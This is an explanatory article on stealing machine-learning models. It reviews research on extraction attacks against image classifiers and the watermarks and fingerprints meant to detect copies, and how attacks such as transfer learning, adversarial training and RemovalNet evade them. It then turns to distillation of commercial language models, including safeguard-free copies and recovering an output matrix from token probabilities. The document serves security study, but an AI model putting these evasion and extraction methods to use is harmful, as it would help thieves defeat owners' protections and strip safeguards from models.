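This is substantial progress, but the best CIFAR-10 copy is still ten points less accurate than the original and would fall outside the five-point limit in the watermark study. The copy reached about 75% accuracy after two million queries and needed another eight million to gain ten more points. The attack works much better on house numbers, where two million queries produced a copy with 95.66% accuracy, compared with 96.48% for the original.

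The low CIFAR-10 accuracy may come partly from a stricter test. Nguyen and colleagues report that the original DisGUIDE experiments scaled the source model's images to the generator's output range. They dropped this step for all three methods because an attacker would rarely know that range.

The cost is also hard to justify. At Google's 2016 price, ten million queries would cost $5,000, while Amazon's annotators would label the whole CIFAR-10 training set for $2,000. Shafran and colleagues calculate that an attack with 20 million queries is cheaper than buying labels only if each query costs less than $0.00012, about a quarter of Google's price. Data-free extraction makes sense mainly for a thief who cannot get the photographs at a reasonable price, or who finds a way to query without paying.

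### The source model as a labelling service

A thief who already has suitable photographs may gain little accuracy by labeling them with the source model instead of an annotator. Shafran and colleagues trained networks on the same examples, labeled with the source model's probabilities, its top label alone, or the true label. The three networks were almost equally accurate on both CIFAR-10 and a language task, using between 1% and 100% of the training set. Probabilities carry more information than a bare label, and they helped the small student network in Hinton and colleagues' experiments a great deal. In Shafran and colleagues' experiments, they gave some advantage when matching images were very scarce or when most of the queries were unrelated to the task.

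They conclude that the thief uses the source model mainly as a labelling service, and not necessarily the cheapest one. They think papers on extraction often exaggerate the threat, because the thief's costs are comparable to the owner's. They make an exception for cases such as medical data, where there may be no cheaper source of labels.

The experiment's design partly determines its result. The attacker's photographs came from the source model's training set, so the source model had been trained on their true labels and would usually return them with high confidence. Its answers to new photographs would contain more mistakes and perhaps more information in the smaller probabilities. The experiment also doesn't settle whether stealing saves money, because a source model that is just a labelling service can still be a very cheap one. Google's price for an answer in 2016 was an eightieth of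 Amazon's price for a label in 2024.

The value of a labelling service also depends on how accurate its labels are. In the fingerprint paper's test with 100 classes, the source model is weak, with an accuracy of 55.70%. Lukas and colleagues list the accuracy of copies trained on its answers and of independent networks trained on true labels.

| Architecture | Trained on true labels | Trained on the source model's answers |
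|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 55.00% | 53.10% |
| ResNet56 | 59.10% | 54.50% |
| DenseNet | 55.95% | 50.95% |
| VGG19 | 54.10% | 52.50% |
| MobileNetV2 | 62.90% | 52.87% |

Every architecture did better when trained on true labels than on the source model's answers, by ten points in the case of MobileNetV2. If the two groups trained on the same pictures, as seems likely, anyone with a good architecture who bought the source model's answers to save on labelling would have ended up with a worse model. Even the most accurate copy was worse than the source model, while three of the five independent networks were better.

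### Getting by with fewer answers

Several researchers have tried to reduce the number of answers a thief needs. Jagielski and co-authors used *semi-supervised learning*, which trains on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones, so they needed only 4,000 answers to make the CIFAR-10 copy that came within 2.5 points of its source model. Semi-supervised methods typically flip, crop or otherwise alter an unlabelled image and train the network to give the same answer to each version.

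At Google's price, the 4,000 answers would have cost $2. Semi-supervised learning made extraction cheaper, but it also reduced the reason for it. An honest developer could apply the same technique to 4,000 true labels, which Amazon's annotators would provide for $160, and would presumably do at least as well.

Choosing queries more cleverly helps only a little. An attacker looking for the most informative images faces the same problem as a developer trying to label as few images as possible, which researchers call *active learning*. Shafran and colleagues point out that the best active learning methods improve accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most 7% with a twentieth of the data and at most 5% with a tenth. They suspect that claims of extraction from very few queries depend more on the data the attacker starts with than on how the queries are chosen.

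Krishna and co-authors gave an early demonstration for language in *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (2019). They copied classifiers built on BERT, a language network that Google had released publicly, by querying them with random text. Both papers by Lukas and co-authors cite this result as evidence that a thief can copy a large model for a fraction of its cost with limited access to domain data.

Shafran and colleagues later examined the same kind of attack on MNLI, a task in which a model judges how two sentences relate. Strings of random letters were much less useful as queries than random real words or sentences from Wikipedia. When the researchers falsified the low-confidence answers, attacks with real words or Wikipedia sentences suffered less than the image attacks had, because such text resembles the task's own sentences. Suitable inputs are thus easier to find for language than for images.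 Using the task's own sentences still helped. Querying with a tenth of the training set produced a copy that scored 77.85%, and querying with half of it produced one that scored 81.94%, compared with 83.64% for the source model.

As BERT also illustrates, training a useful classifier takes far fewer labels once a developer can download a network that can already process a language or recognise common shapes. In the watermark study by Lukas and colleagues, starting from a public network trained on Open Images cut the number of images needed to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier by about three quarters. On ImageNet, the same approach saved computation but not data, and both kinds of attack needed at least 500,000 images. Lukas and colleagues also cite work with networks pre-trained on up to 300 million images. Other researchers adapted these networks to ImageNet with as few as ten examples per class,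 or 10,000 labels in total, which would cost $400 at Amazon's price.

### How scarce the labels were in the experiments

Neither of the two papers defines how few labels count as few. The reason they give for the assumption suggests a definition, though. Labels are scarce if the best model an attacker can train on them alone falls short of an acceptable copy:

accuracy from the attacker's own labels < source model's accuracy − largest acceptable stealing loss

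An attacker who doesn't meet this condition could submit an independently trained model. The owner's test would correctly clear that model, so the result wouldn't be a failure of the fingerprint or watermark.

The fingerprint paper gives some attackers true labels for 50% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images and fills in the rest with the source model's answers. The extra labels help the copy evade the fingerprint, but they hardly affect its accuracy:

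| Share of true labels | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.22% |
| 50% | 89.54% |
| 60% | 89.13% |
| 70% | 89.43% |
| 80% | 89.33% |

We can't tell whether these attackers needed the source model without knowing how accurate a network becomes when it trains on the true labels alone. Neither the paper's tables nor those of the watermark study include this test.

Shafran and colleagues' copies reached 92.09% accuracy when trained on half of the CIFAR-10 training images. That is 3.45 points below their source model, just within the 3.75-point loss that the fingerprint paper allows. True labels worked about as well as the source model's answers. The comparison is rough because the two papers use different networks, but an attacker with half of the true labels could probably have trained an acceptable classifier without stealing anything, and one with 80% almost certainly could have.

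In the watermark study, at most a third of the attacker's data may have true labels. A third of the CIFAR-10 training set is about 16,700 images, probably slightly too few to train an acceptable classifier from scratch. But the attackers in this study also have a public pre-trained network, and with it, about 5,000 images labelled by the source model were enough. Even if only a third of the 16,700 images had true labels, more than 5,500 would be labelled. If true labels are as useful as the source model's answers, these attackers did not need to steal the model either.

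The assumption is more plausible for ImageNet. A third of its training images is about 427,000, fewer than the 500,000 that a successful copy required even with the pre-trained network. A stronger public network could change this too. Whether labels are scarce depends on what anyone can download at the time, so a threat model that was realistic for a task in 2019 may no longer be.

A test that gives the attacker unrealistically many labels is still valid if the fingerprint passes, because the extra labels can only help the attacker. But if an attacker with half of the labels defeats the fingerprint, the owner learns little about theft, because that attacker could have trained a model instead of stealing one.

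### Reasons to steal when labels are plentiful

An attacker who wants a copy for reconnaissance has reason to steal even when labels are plentiful, because a model trained independently on true labels doesn't share the original's particular weaknesses. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* notes that a copy can also help an attacker recover training data or reconstruct sensitive inputs from a model's outputs. For example, an attacker might copy a hospital's classifier to get at patients' data, even if every label it produces were freely available.

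Stealing can also be faster than hiring annotators, who may need weeks to produce labels that an API returns in hours. A competitor who wants to enter a market quickly might accept some legal risk to avoid the wait. A thief may also want knowledge that no annotator can supply, such as what the source model learned from the owner's large private collection, when the thief has labels for only a small public one.

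Finally, someone who steals the parameter file can combine it with their own labels. In the 100-class test, Lukas and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of the source model, which had 55.70% accuracy, and obtained a copy with 61.30%. An independent network of the same architecture scored 55.00%. Some of the gain may come from longer training. But if the labels contributed to it, this thief has more reason to steal the file when labels are plentiful, which is the opposite of what the threat model assumes.

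## What happened when verification was tested

The owner needs inputs on which copies of the source model (surrogates) give the same output as the source model and independently trained models (reference models) do not. Lukas and colleagues call these inputs *conferrable adversarial examples*. For example, the owner might slightly alter a photograph of a cat so that the source model labels it "dog". The image is conferrable if surrogates also label it "dog" and reference models do not. If every other classifier labels it "dog", or none does, the image cannot distinguish a copy from an independently trained model.

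### Finding inputs that only copies get wrong

The owner selects images for the fingerprint by their *conferrability*, which is the share of surrogates that give the target label, here "dog", multiplied by the share of reference models that do not. The score is 1 if the image fools every surrogate and no reference model, and 0 if it fools all the models or none. With the smallest alterations, the match rates are 85% for unseen surrogates and 42% for unseen reference models, so the average score is about 0.85 × 0.58 = 0.49. With the largest, the rates rise to 98% and 75% and the score falls to about 0.98 × 0.25 = 0.24, presumably because a strong enough alteration makes a cat look like a dog to any classifier.

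An owner can't search for such images by gradient descent on the score itself, because the share of models that answer "dog" changes in jumps. Lukas and colleagues replace it with average outputs. They join the owner's 18 surrogates and 18 reference models into one large network and compute for every class

average output of the surrogates × (1 − average output of the reference models)

Suppose the surrogates give an altered image of a cat an average probability of 80% for "dog" and 15% for "cat", while the reference models give 10% and 85%. The product is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for "dog" and 0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 0.02 for "cat". The search changes the pixels to raise the largest product. Two more terms in the loss push the source model away from its original answer and keep the surrogates' answers close to its new one. No pixel may change by more than a fixed limit. For most of the CIFAR-10 results the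 limit is 0.025, or about 6 of 256 brightness levels if brightness runs from 0 to 1.

The owner's main cost is training the 36 models. This would come to about $1,550, based on the watermark study's figure of $43 for a standard ImageNet network. The researchers concede that the method may be impractical where training even one model is prohibitively expensive.

The examples scored almost perfectly on the 36 models used to make them, but only 0.49 at best on models the search had not seen. So the hypothesis that conferrability carries over to unseen models is only partly right. Lukas and colleagues suggest that a larger collection of models would help. They also found that changing the weights on the three terms of the loss raised the average score at the 0.025 limit from 0.40 to 0.49.

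### Which copies the fingerprint recognised

The source model in the CIFAR-10 tests is 89.30% accurate. An attack succeeds if the copy is at least 85.55% accurate and matches the key on less than 75% of the fingerprint, the threshold for the 0.025 limit. The results are averages over three runs of each attack.

| Attack family | Copy's accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, four variants | 87.25–89.59% | Recognised |
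| Moderate pruning | 86.97–88.00% | Recognised |
| Heavy pruning | 83.36% | Too inaccurate |
| Retraining on the source model's answers, four architectures | 89.22–90.91% | Recognised |
| Retraining with related images (CINIC) | 87.06% | Recognised |
| Two published extraction attacks | 87.34–88.74% | Recognised |
| *Knockoff Nets* | 84.55% | Too inaccurate |
| Transfer learning with related images | 88.15% | Recognised |
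| Transfer learning with matching images | 89.59% | Escapes |
| Adversarial training from scratch | 89.75% | Escapes |
| Retraining with half of the labels true | 89.54% | Recognised |

The fingerprint survived all the ordinary ways of copying the model. Fine-tuned copies kept it, as expected, because they start from the source model's own weights. More surprisingly, networks that started from random weights and learned only from the source model's outputs also kept it, even when the thief chose a different architecture or received only labels. A source model therefore passes on some of its peculiar weaknesses through its outputs on ordinary photographs. Backdoor watermarks are not linked to the model's ordinary outputs in this way.

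Copies trained on CINIC images matched the key more often than copies trained on CIFAR-10 images, although they were 2.16 points less accurate. Reference models trained on CINIC matched it much less often than those trained on CIFAR-10. The gap in match rates between copies and reference models was therefore wider when both were trained on images the owner had not used. A real rival would usually have collected its own data, so in this respect the main CIFAR-10 experiment is a harder test than owners are likely to face in practice.

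Two attacks evaded verification. One was *transfer learning*, in which the thief takes a network already trained on other images, here small ImageNet pictures, and continues training it on the source model's answers. This removed the fingerprint when the thief had CIFAR-10 images, but not with CINIC images. Lukas and colleagues noticed that the pre-trained network exceeded 80% accuracy after one pass over the CIFAR-10 data, and they suspect it needed so few updates that it didn't pick up the source model's weaknesses.

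*Adversarial training*, which teaches a network to resist small deliberate alterations, was the more effective of the two. Copies trained this way from scratch matched the key on only 15% of the fingerprint. Reference models match the key more than half the time, so such a copy looks less like the source model than an honest rival's model does. The owner can't treat a very low match as suspicious, because an honest rival who uses adversarial training will also score low. The researchers suggest including adversarially trained models when making the fingerprint, but they did not test this. It may be difficult, because the fingerprint consists of small alterations, which these models are trained to resist, and larger alterations also fool more reference models.

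Neither escape needs the source model's parameters, only suitable photographs and, for transfer learning, a public pre-trained network.

In the experiment with partial labels, the more true labels the thief had, the less the copy agreed with the key. Lukas and colleagues claim robustness against attackers with up to 50% true labels, but not against those with 60%, 70% or 80%. The failures above 50% are weak evidence about theft, because attackers with that many true labels probably had no need to steal a model.

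In a harder test, the researchers trained 14 surrogates and 15 reference models, with several architectures, on 100 classes of small ImageNet pictures. Copies made by retraining matched the key on 90% to 99% of the fingerprint, except for one with the VGG19 architecture, which matched on 76%. The highest match among reference models was 61%. A threshold of 70% would have separated the two groups, but the 87% threshold the researchers used for CIFAR-10, with alterations of the same size, would have missed the VGG19 copy. An owner therefore has to find a new threshold for every task and test enough architectures to reveal such outliers. The ImageNet results do not include adversarial training or transfer learning.

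### The comparison with IPGuard

*IPGuard*, by Cao and colleagues, is an earlier fingerprint that uses images close to the source model's decision boundary, where the model's answer changes from one class to another. They designed it for modified copies of the model, and their definition of robustness leaves out extraction. Lukas and colleagues compared the two fingerprints on copies made by retraining, using 100 images for each.

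The evaluation used the ROC curve, which avoids having to choose a threshold. For every possible threshold, it plots the share of surrogates that the owner recognises against the share of reference models that the owner wrongly identifies as stolen. The area under this curve (AUC) here equals the probability that a randomly chosen surrogate matches the key more often than a randomly chosen reference model. Ten surrogates and ten reference models form 100 surrogate-reference pairs, and an AUC of 1.0 means the surrogate matches more often in all of them.

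The conferrable fingerprint had an AUC of 1.0, while IPGuard's was 0.63. On average, retrained surrogates gave the answer IPGuard expected for 17.61% of its images, and reference models did so for 16.29%. A network that learns from the source model's answers therefore hardly inherits what IPGuard measures.

The perfect score, an AUC of 1.0, came from testing about ten models of each kind. Every surrogate was made by ordinary retraining, so the score does not reflect the two attacks that remove the fingerprint. It also shows only that some threshold separates these particular models, while an owner has to choose a threshold before seeing the suspect model.

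### Eleven watermarks, one list of attacks

Designers of watermarks had each tested their own scheme against a small set of attacks. In a 2021 study, Lukas and colleagues tested eleven schemes against the same long list of attacks. Four of the schemes are backdoors, which make the model give preset answers to trigger images. Three depend on the source model, including Frontier Stitching and a scheme by Jia and co-authors. Three write a message into the weights or the activity of hidden neurons. The last, DAWN, falsifies a few of the service's answers.

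The papers proposing these schemes made different claims about robustness. For seven schemes, they did not specify whether robustness included extraction. For one backdoor, the claim assumed a limit on the attacker's running time. The papers claimed robustness against any removal attack only for Frontier Stitching, DAWN and Jia's scheme. A scheme's failure against extraction therefore did not always contradict its paper's claim, but an owner who relied on the scheme would still have lost the evidence.

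The source models were 94.20% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 75.48% on ImageNet. Attackers knew the architecture and which scheme the owner had chosen, but not the secret key, and their copies could lose up to five points of accuracy. Most schemes and attacks have adjustable settings, so a watermark might fail only because the researchers chose its settings badly. To rule this out, they treated the choice as a game between two players. In an invented example of such a game, each entry is the accuracy of the thief's copy, or zero if the copy is recognised or too inaccurate.

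| Owner's choice | First attack setting | Second attack setting |
|---|---|---|
| Faint watermark | 91% | 88% |
| Strong watermark | 0 | 87% |

The owner expects the thief to pick the best reply. That reply produces a copy with 91% accuracy against the faint watermark and 87% against the strong one, so the owner chooses the strong watermark and the thief chooses the second setting. This is a *Nash equilibrium* because neither gains by changing their choice alone. The scheme still fails, because the thief escapes detection with an 87% accurate copy. It would count as robust only if one row contained only zeros. The method guards against unfair settings only among those the researchers selected by hand.

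No scheme was robust. On CIFAR-10, a thief could remove any of the eleven watermarks and lose less than one point of accuracy. On ImageNet, removing Jia's watermark lowered accuracy by three points, and removing any other lowered it by at most two. The watermarks would have been even easier to remove if the thresholds had been strict enough for a lawsuit.

Preprocessing the customers' images often weakened a watermark but seldom removed it. Modification attacks removed every watermark on CIFAR-10 and all but Jia's on ImageNet. DAWN is a special case because it protects only the service, so the attacker first had to extract a copy, and that step already removed the watermark.

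Extraction attacks were the most effective family overall. Jia's scheme was designed to survive them. The owner trains the source model so that its internal representations of marked and ordinary images overlap, which should make a copy that learns the ordinary task also learn the mark. On both datasets, the mark survived retraining with the same architecture, but transfer learning removed it. Lukas and colleagues think the mark sits in simple visual features, which a pre-trained network already has and does not learn again from the source model.

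Some of these results depended on attacks that the researchers had tailored to a particular scheme. Retraining and transfer learning removed Uchida and colleagues' message from the weights, but among the modification attacks, only a tailored one did. Ordinary retraining removed DAWN on ImageNet, but removing it on CIFAR-10 took a tailored attack. Tests that use only general-purpose attacks can miss such weaknesses, and a thief who knows the scheme will look for them.

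*Knockoff Nets*, which uses images from another domain, left almost all of the watermarks in place on CIFAR-10. In the fingerprint paper, transfer learning also failed when the thief had only related images. In both studies, the owner was much better off against a thief who lacked the right kind of images.

Time did not prevent attackers from removing watermarks. On CIFAR-10, where training an unmarked model took about an hour, transfer learning took roughly 40% of that time, and on ImageNet it took roughly a quarter of the training time. Most other extraction attacks took much longer than modifying the model, and some CIFAR-10 watermarks took negligible time to remove. Embedding a watermark was also a small burden for owners. It took 9% to 20% of the training time on CIFAR-10, depending on the type of watermark, and at most about 1.6% on ImageNet. It usually lowered accuracy by about one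 point, although DeepSigns lowered it by more than three on ImageNet.

Average accuracy can hide more serious damage to the source model. With some schemes, including Jia's, the model sometimes stopped recognising one entire class. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, this lowers accuracy by only about 0.1 percentage points, but customers who need that class would notice. Lukas and colleagues recommend checking the accuracy of each class separately.

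A thief may not know which watermark the owner has used, so the researchers looked for one attack that would remove all eleven. They found none that did so on ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, they write that transfer learning removes every watermark, but their results table shows DAWN surviving it. They then ran attacks in sequence, and transfer learning combined with one modification attack removed all eleven on both datasets. A thief with suitable photographs and a public pre-trained network would not need to find out how the owner had marked the model.

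Lukas and colleagues do not conclude that watermarking is impossible, and they call some fingerprints promising. But transfer learning with matching images also removes their own fingerprint on CIFAR-10, so switching from watermarks to fingerprints would not by itself protect an owner against the most useful attack in the study.

### An attack designed to remove fingerprints

Until 2023, most work on removal was about watermarks. Yao and colleagues then published RemovalNet, which they describe as the first comprehensive study of removing fingerprints. Their attacker has the source model's parameters and a small set of images from either the owner's training set or a similar public collection, and wants to avoid the expense of retraining. The attack alters the behavior that fingerprints measure, while the stolen model still classifies correctly.

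The tests covered four verification methods, including IPGuard, and used ten copies for each attack. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results for IPGuard. The source model was 90.58% accurate, and the threshold was a 25% match.

| Model | Accuracy | Match with IPGuard's key | Recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly fine-tuned copy | 88.21% | 88.5% | 10 of 10 |
| Distilled copy | 86.37% | 88.5% | 10 of 10 |
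| Copy after RemovalNet, owner's images | 87.17% | 6.1% | 0 of 10 |
| Copy after RemovalNet, similar images | 86.81% | 0.2% | 0 of 10 |
| Independent model | 86.69% | 1.0% | 0 of 10 |

After the attack, the stolen model was about as accurate as an independent one, and verification found about as little sign of copying in it. The other three methods gave the same results, even though the verifier in this study had the parameters of both models. One of the methods measures the distance between the two models' outputs at an inner layer, which was 0.01 for a lightly fine-tuned copy, 10.72 for independent models and 12.62 after RemovalNet with the owner's images. An attacker who alters the model's inner workings can therefore evade verification even when the owner can inspect them.

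The results on other tasks were similar. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.13% to 69.39%, and IPGuard's match was 0.3%. For a skin lesion classifier, accuracy fell from 98.81% to 97.29% when the attacker had some of the owner's images, and to 94.35% when the images came from another medical collection. An attacker without the owner's images therefore gets a less accurate medical model, though the loss here was under five points.

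The table also helps to explain IPGuard's poor result in the fingerprint paper, where retrained copies matched its key only 17.61% of the time. The distilled copies made by Yao and colleagues matched it 88.5% of the time, but these reused the source model's parameters, while the retrained copies started from random weights. Although the networks and implementations differ, IPGuard seems much better at detecting copies that reuse the source model's weights than copies that only learn from its answers.

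The conferrable fingerprint is not among RemovalNet's four targets, so its strength against this attack is unknown. But RemovalNet exploits a common weakness. Designers had mostly tested their fingerprints against routine changes such as fine-tuning and pruning, not changes aimed at the fingerprint. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in language models when they bypassed ten recent fingerprinting schemes in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*

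### The fingerprints of 2026

Newer fingerprinting methods for image classifiers try to control how far their test images lie from the source model's decision boundary. An image very close to the boundary is distinctive, but a little fine-tuning can shift the boundary past it. An image far beyond the boundary still works after fine-tuning, but independent models may misclassify it too. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) derives limits for this distance. The paper assumes an attacker who obtains an unauthorised copy of the model, modifies it without losing much accuracy, and sells access to it through an API.

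Their method, AnaFP, starts with a photograph that the source model classifies confidently and finds the smallest alteration that changes the answer. It then stretches that alteration by a factor τ, which has to satisfy

1 + 2e / (g × d) < τ < m / (2 × L × d)

Here d is the size of the smallest alteration, g is how steeply the source model's preference between the two labels changes at the boundary, and e is the most that a thief's modifications can shift any class score. For independent models, m is the smallest lead of the correct label on the unaltered photograph, and L is the upper limit on how fast their scores can change as the image changes.

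The lower limit on τ keeps the image recognisable in a stolen copy. The source model prefers the stretched image's new label by about (τ − 1) × g × d. This lead must exceed 2e, because a thief's modification can lower the new label's score by e and raise the old one's by e. The upper limit protects innocent firms. An independent model's correct score can fall by at most L × τ × d, and a wrong score can rise by as much, so 2 × L × τ × d must be less than the correct label's lead, m.

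With d = 0.5, g = 4, e = 0.5, m = 6 and L = 3, the factor must be between 1.5 and 2. If the thief can shift scores by 1 instead of 0.5, the lower limit rises to 2 and no suitable factor exists, so AnaFP discards the photograph.

The tested version does not provide the guarantee that the formula appears to offer. The true limits depend on every possible stolen copy and every possible independent model, but Yang and colleagues estimated them from six of each. No photograph qualified when they used nearly worst-case estimates, so they relaxed the limits until m and L described a typical independent model instead of an extreme one. With those limits, 56 images qualified. The lower limit also approximates the boundary region as a straight slope.

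The researchers ran larger experiments than those of 2019, using 120 stolen copies and 120 independent models that they had not used to make the fingerprint. They also reran six earlier methods. Among these, UAP applies one alteration to many images, and ADV-TRA uses chains of images that cross several boundaries. AKH uses the source model's natural mistakes, while MarginFinger and GMFIP train a network to generate the test images. The table gives the AUC on CIFAR-10.

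| Fingerprint | All copies | Fine-tuning | Adversarial training | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnaFP | 0.957 | 0.979 | 0.983 | 0.756 |
| ADV-TRA | 0.878 | 0.923 | 0.742 | 0.660 |
| UAP | 0.850 | 0.868 | 0.783 | 0.679 |
| GMFIP | 0.814 | 0.779 | 0.711 | 0.591 |
| AKH | 0.723 | 0.848 | 0.627 | 0.616 |
| IPGuard | 0.715 | 0.741 | 0.616 | 0.559 |
| MarginFinger | 0.671 | 0.658 | 0.672 | 0.554 |

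AnaFP did best in every column, and its results are strong except on distilled copies, even though the owner had included such copies among the models used to make the fingerprint. Yang and colleagues list distillation among modifications, but it trains a new network to imitate the stolen one, which is extraction in the terms used by Lukas and his co-authors. Only 20 of the 120 copies came from distillation, so the overall figure of 0.957 barely reflects it. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, AnaFP's AUC for distilled copies was 0.596, not far above guessing, and UAP's was 0.598.

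In one test on CIFAR-10, AnaFP correctly flagged 80% of the distilled copies and wrongly flagged 22% of the independent models. If an owner checked 100 products at those rates, ten of them distilled copies, the test would flag eight of the copies and about 20 of the 90 independent products, so roughly seven in ten of the owner's accusations would be wrong.

Two older methods, IPGuard and AKH, scored 0.559 and 0.616 on distilled copies. IPGuard's score supports another laboratory's earlier finding that it hardly detects copies trained from scratch. AKH directly tests whether a copy inherits the source model's ordinary mistakes, so its score suggests that these mistakes are weak evidence against a distilled copy.

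The conferrable fingerprint's AUC of 1.0 on extraction can't be compared directly with AnaFP's 0.756, because the tests used different networks and different ways of copying. Yang and colleagues cite the conferrable examples paper but did not include the method in their comparison. AnaFP's 0.983 was measured against an attacker who applies adversarial training to the stolen model. This doesn't establish that AnaFP has solved the problem of adversarial training, since the attacker who defeated the conferrable fingerprint trained a resistant network from scratch on the source model's answers.

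Members of the same group place the images differently in *IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which also assumes a thief who modifies a stolen model. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and on small pictures of clothing, earlier fingerprints failed to identify modified copies, failed to separate them from independent models, or both. They argue that these fingerprints place each image near a single boundary. An image near the boundary between cat and dog might get 52% for "dog" and 46% for "cat", so a small change to the model reverses the answer. IrisFP looks for images near the point where the regions of all the classes meet. With ten classes, such an image could get 30% for "dog" and about 8% for each of the others. The lead is then 22 points instead of six, although the image is still close to every boundary.

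Each test image also comes with several slightly altered versions, which the source model should label differently and independent models should tend to label alike. The owner tries these groups on known copies and known independent models and keeps those that separate the two best. Every group gets its own threshold:

threshold = (μ_c / σ_c + μ_i / σ_i) / (1 / σ_c + 1 / σ_i)

where μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the match rate among copies, and μ_i and σ_i are the same for independent models. If copies match on 90% of a group on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and independent models on 30%, with a standard deviation of 15, the threshold is 75%. That is three standard deviations from both means, so neither kind of error is favoured. A single threshold for the whole fingerprint cannot adapt in this way to images that differ in reliability.

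Geng and colleagues report that IrisFP consistently outperforms earlier methods. They also say that earlier fingerprints of this type were made without considering modified copies or independent models, which is not true of the conferrable fingerprint, whose owner trains 36 models to compare surrogates with reference models. IrisFP does add the use of modified copies, where Lukas and his co-authors had used only retrained ones. This suits a defence against a thief who takes the parameter file. A customer who trains a resistant copy on the API's answers is a different attacker, and Geng and colleagues set out to withstand adversarial training only as a way to alter a model the thief already has.

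## How the threat model fits commercial language models

A classifier picks one answer from a fixed list. A commercial language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the service draws one. The same model can write programs, solve mathematical problems and operate software, so no single accuracy figure describes it. Lukas and colleagues assume a thief who wants a copy as accurate as the original, is short of labels, and must get the finished copy past the owner's test. The first two assumptions apply to language models with some changes. The third fits badly, because the owners who complained of theft in 2026 mostly detected it by monitoring their customers.

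### A copy of selected skills

By choosing which prompts to send and how many, a developer can target specific skills, as CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, points out. A competitor with a good general model of its own may want only the source model's skill at programming. The stealing loss then needs a separate value for each skill:

stealing loss on a skill = source model's score on it − surrogate's score on it

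Suppose the source model scores 80% on programming and 75% on medicine, and the surrogate scores 78% and 50%. The average loss is 13.5 points, far above the five-point limit in the watermark study. But a thief who sells a programming assistant is affected only by the two-point loss on programming.

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a similarly uneven profile. The US government accuses Moonshot of training it on an Anthropic model's answers, which Moonshot denies. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint test by British and American government institutes in July 2026. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, K3 averaged 32.2%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 steps and the US models 28.5. The Decoder suggests that distillation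 may explain the gap, but ordinary differences in training data could also explain it, so an uneven profile is poor evidence of copying.

A thief may also prefer a copy that lacks the original's safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, warns that a surrogate can learn a skill without the safeguards that govern its use. For example, a surrogate might learn to find flaws in software from thousands of harmless answers, then help with attacks that the source model would refuse to assist. Perfect fidelity would be a disadvantage to this thief even if the source model never made a mistake.

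### What the attacker is short of

Prompts correspond to the unlabelled photographs, and the source model's answers correspond to the labels. Prompts are easy to obtain because anyone can write them or take them from public text. Many have no single correct answer, and a good answer can be expensive. Amazon's four cents buys a label such as "cat", but a specialist may need hours to write a worked solution to a hard programming problem.

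A set of model answers collected for training can be small. Clubic's *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude* summarises a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents. In one of them, a study from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They then further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a team pays for an answer once and can then train on it repeatedly.

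Under the definition used for classifiers, the resulting model is a surrogate of o1, although those examples are a tiny share of the text it learned from. The distinction between a surrogate and a reference model is also unclear when a developer has never queried another company's service. People post commercial models' answers on the web, and a rival that trains on web pages will learn from some of them.

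The source model can also supply grades instead of answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, from February 2026, accuses the Chinese company DeepSeek of using Claude as a *reward model* by having it grade answers against a rubric. A reward model scores a model's attempts so that further training can make the better ones more likely. In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, the surrogate learns from its own answers, and the source model contributes only the scores. None of the extraction attacks in Lukas and colleagues' list works this way. A score carries much less information than a page of text, so the surrogate presumably inherits fewer of the source model's peculiarities, leaving less for a fingerprint to detect.

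For programming and mathematics, correct labels need not be scarce, because a computer can run a program or check a result. Developers with enough computing power can then train with reinforcement learning and no teacher. Lukas and colleagues assume the attacker has unlimited computing power, but US export controls limit the advanced chips that Chinese developers can buy. CNAS lists adversarial distillation next to chip smuggling and industrial espionage as ways for China to catch up. According to Clubic's summary, distillation reduces some costs but does not transfer every capability or remove the need for computing power.

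Time may matter more. Computer Weekly quotes Anthropic as saying that competitors can acquire powerful capabilities "in a fraction of the time", and at a fraction of the cost, of developing them independently. Anthropic has an interest in this claim, and a fair test would need two teams with equal budgets, one with access to the source model and one without. The claim is still plausible, because leading models are replaced within months. Assuming that the attacker has unlimited computing power doesn't weaken a security claim, but it hides one of the main reasons to steal a model, which is to avoid the time and cost of developing one.

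### From text to parameters

There are several grades of access to a model between seeing only its answers and having its full parameters. Developers who distil their own models can use internal scores or the activity of hidden layers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, contrasts this with adversarial distillation, which often relies on covert or indirect access.

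| What the attacker has | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Text only | One drawn token at each step, without the alternatives |
| Token probabilities | How likely the model considered the alternatives |
| Hidden reasoning | Intermediate steps that the provider withholds from customers |
| Open weights | All parameters, lawfully downloaded under a licence |
| Stolen weights | All parameters of a model that the owner never released |

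Token probabilities once gave away part of a commercial model's parameters. A language model's last layer multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a matrix W, which has one row for each token:

token scores = W × internal numbers

A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, while h may be about 2,000. Every possible list of scores therefore lies in a space of only h dimensions, just as every point on a tabletop needs only two coordinates even though the room has three dimensions. An attacker who collects more than h lists can learn h by counting how many are linearly independent. A standard factorisation of the same lists then gives W, up to an unknown h-by-h matrix.

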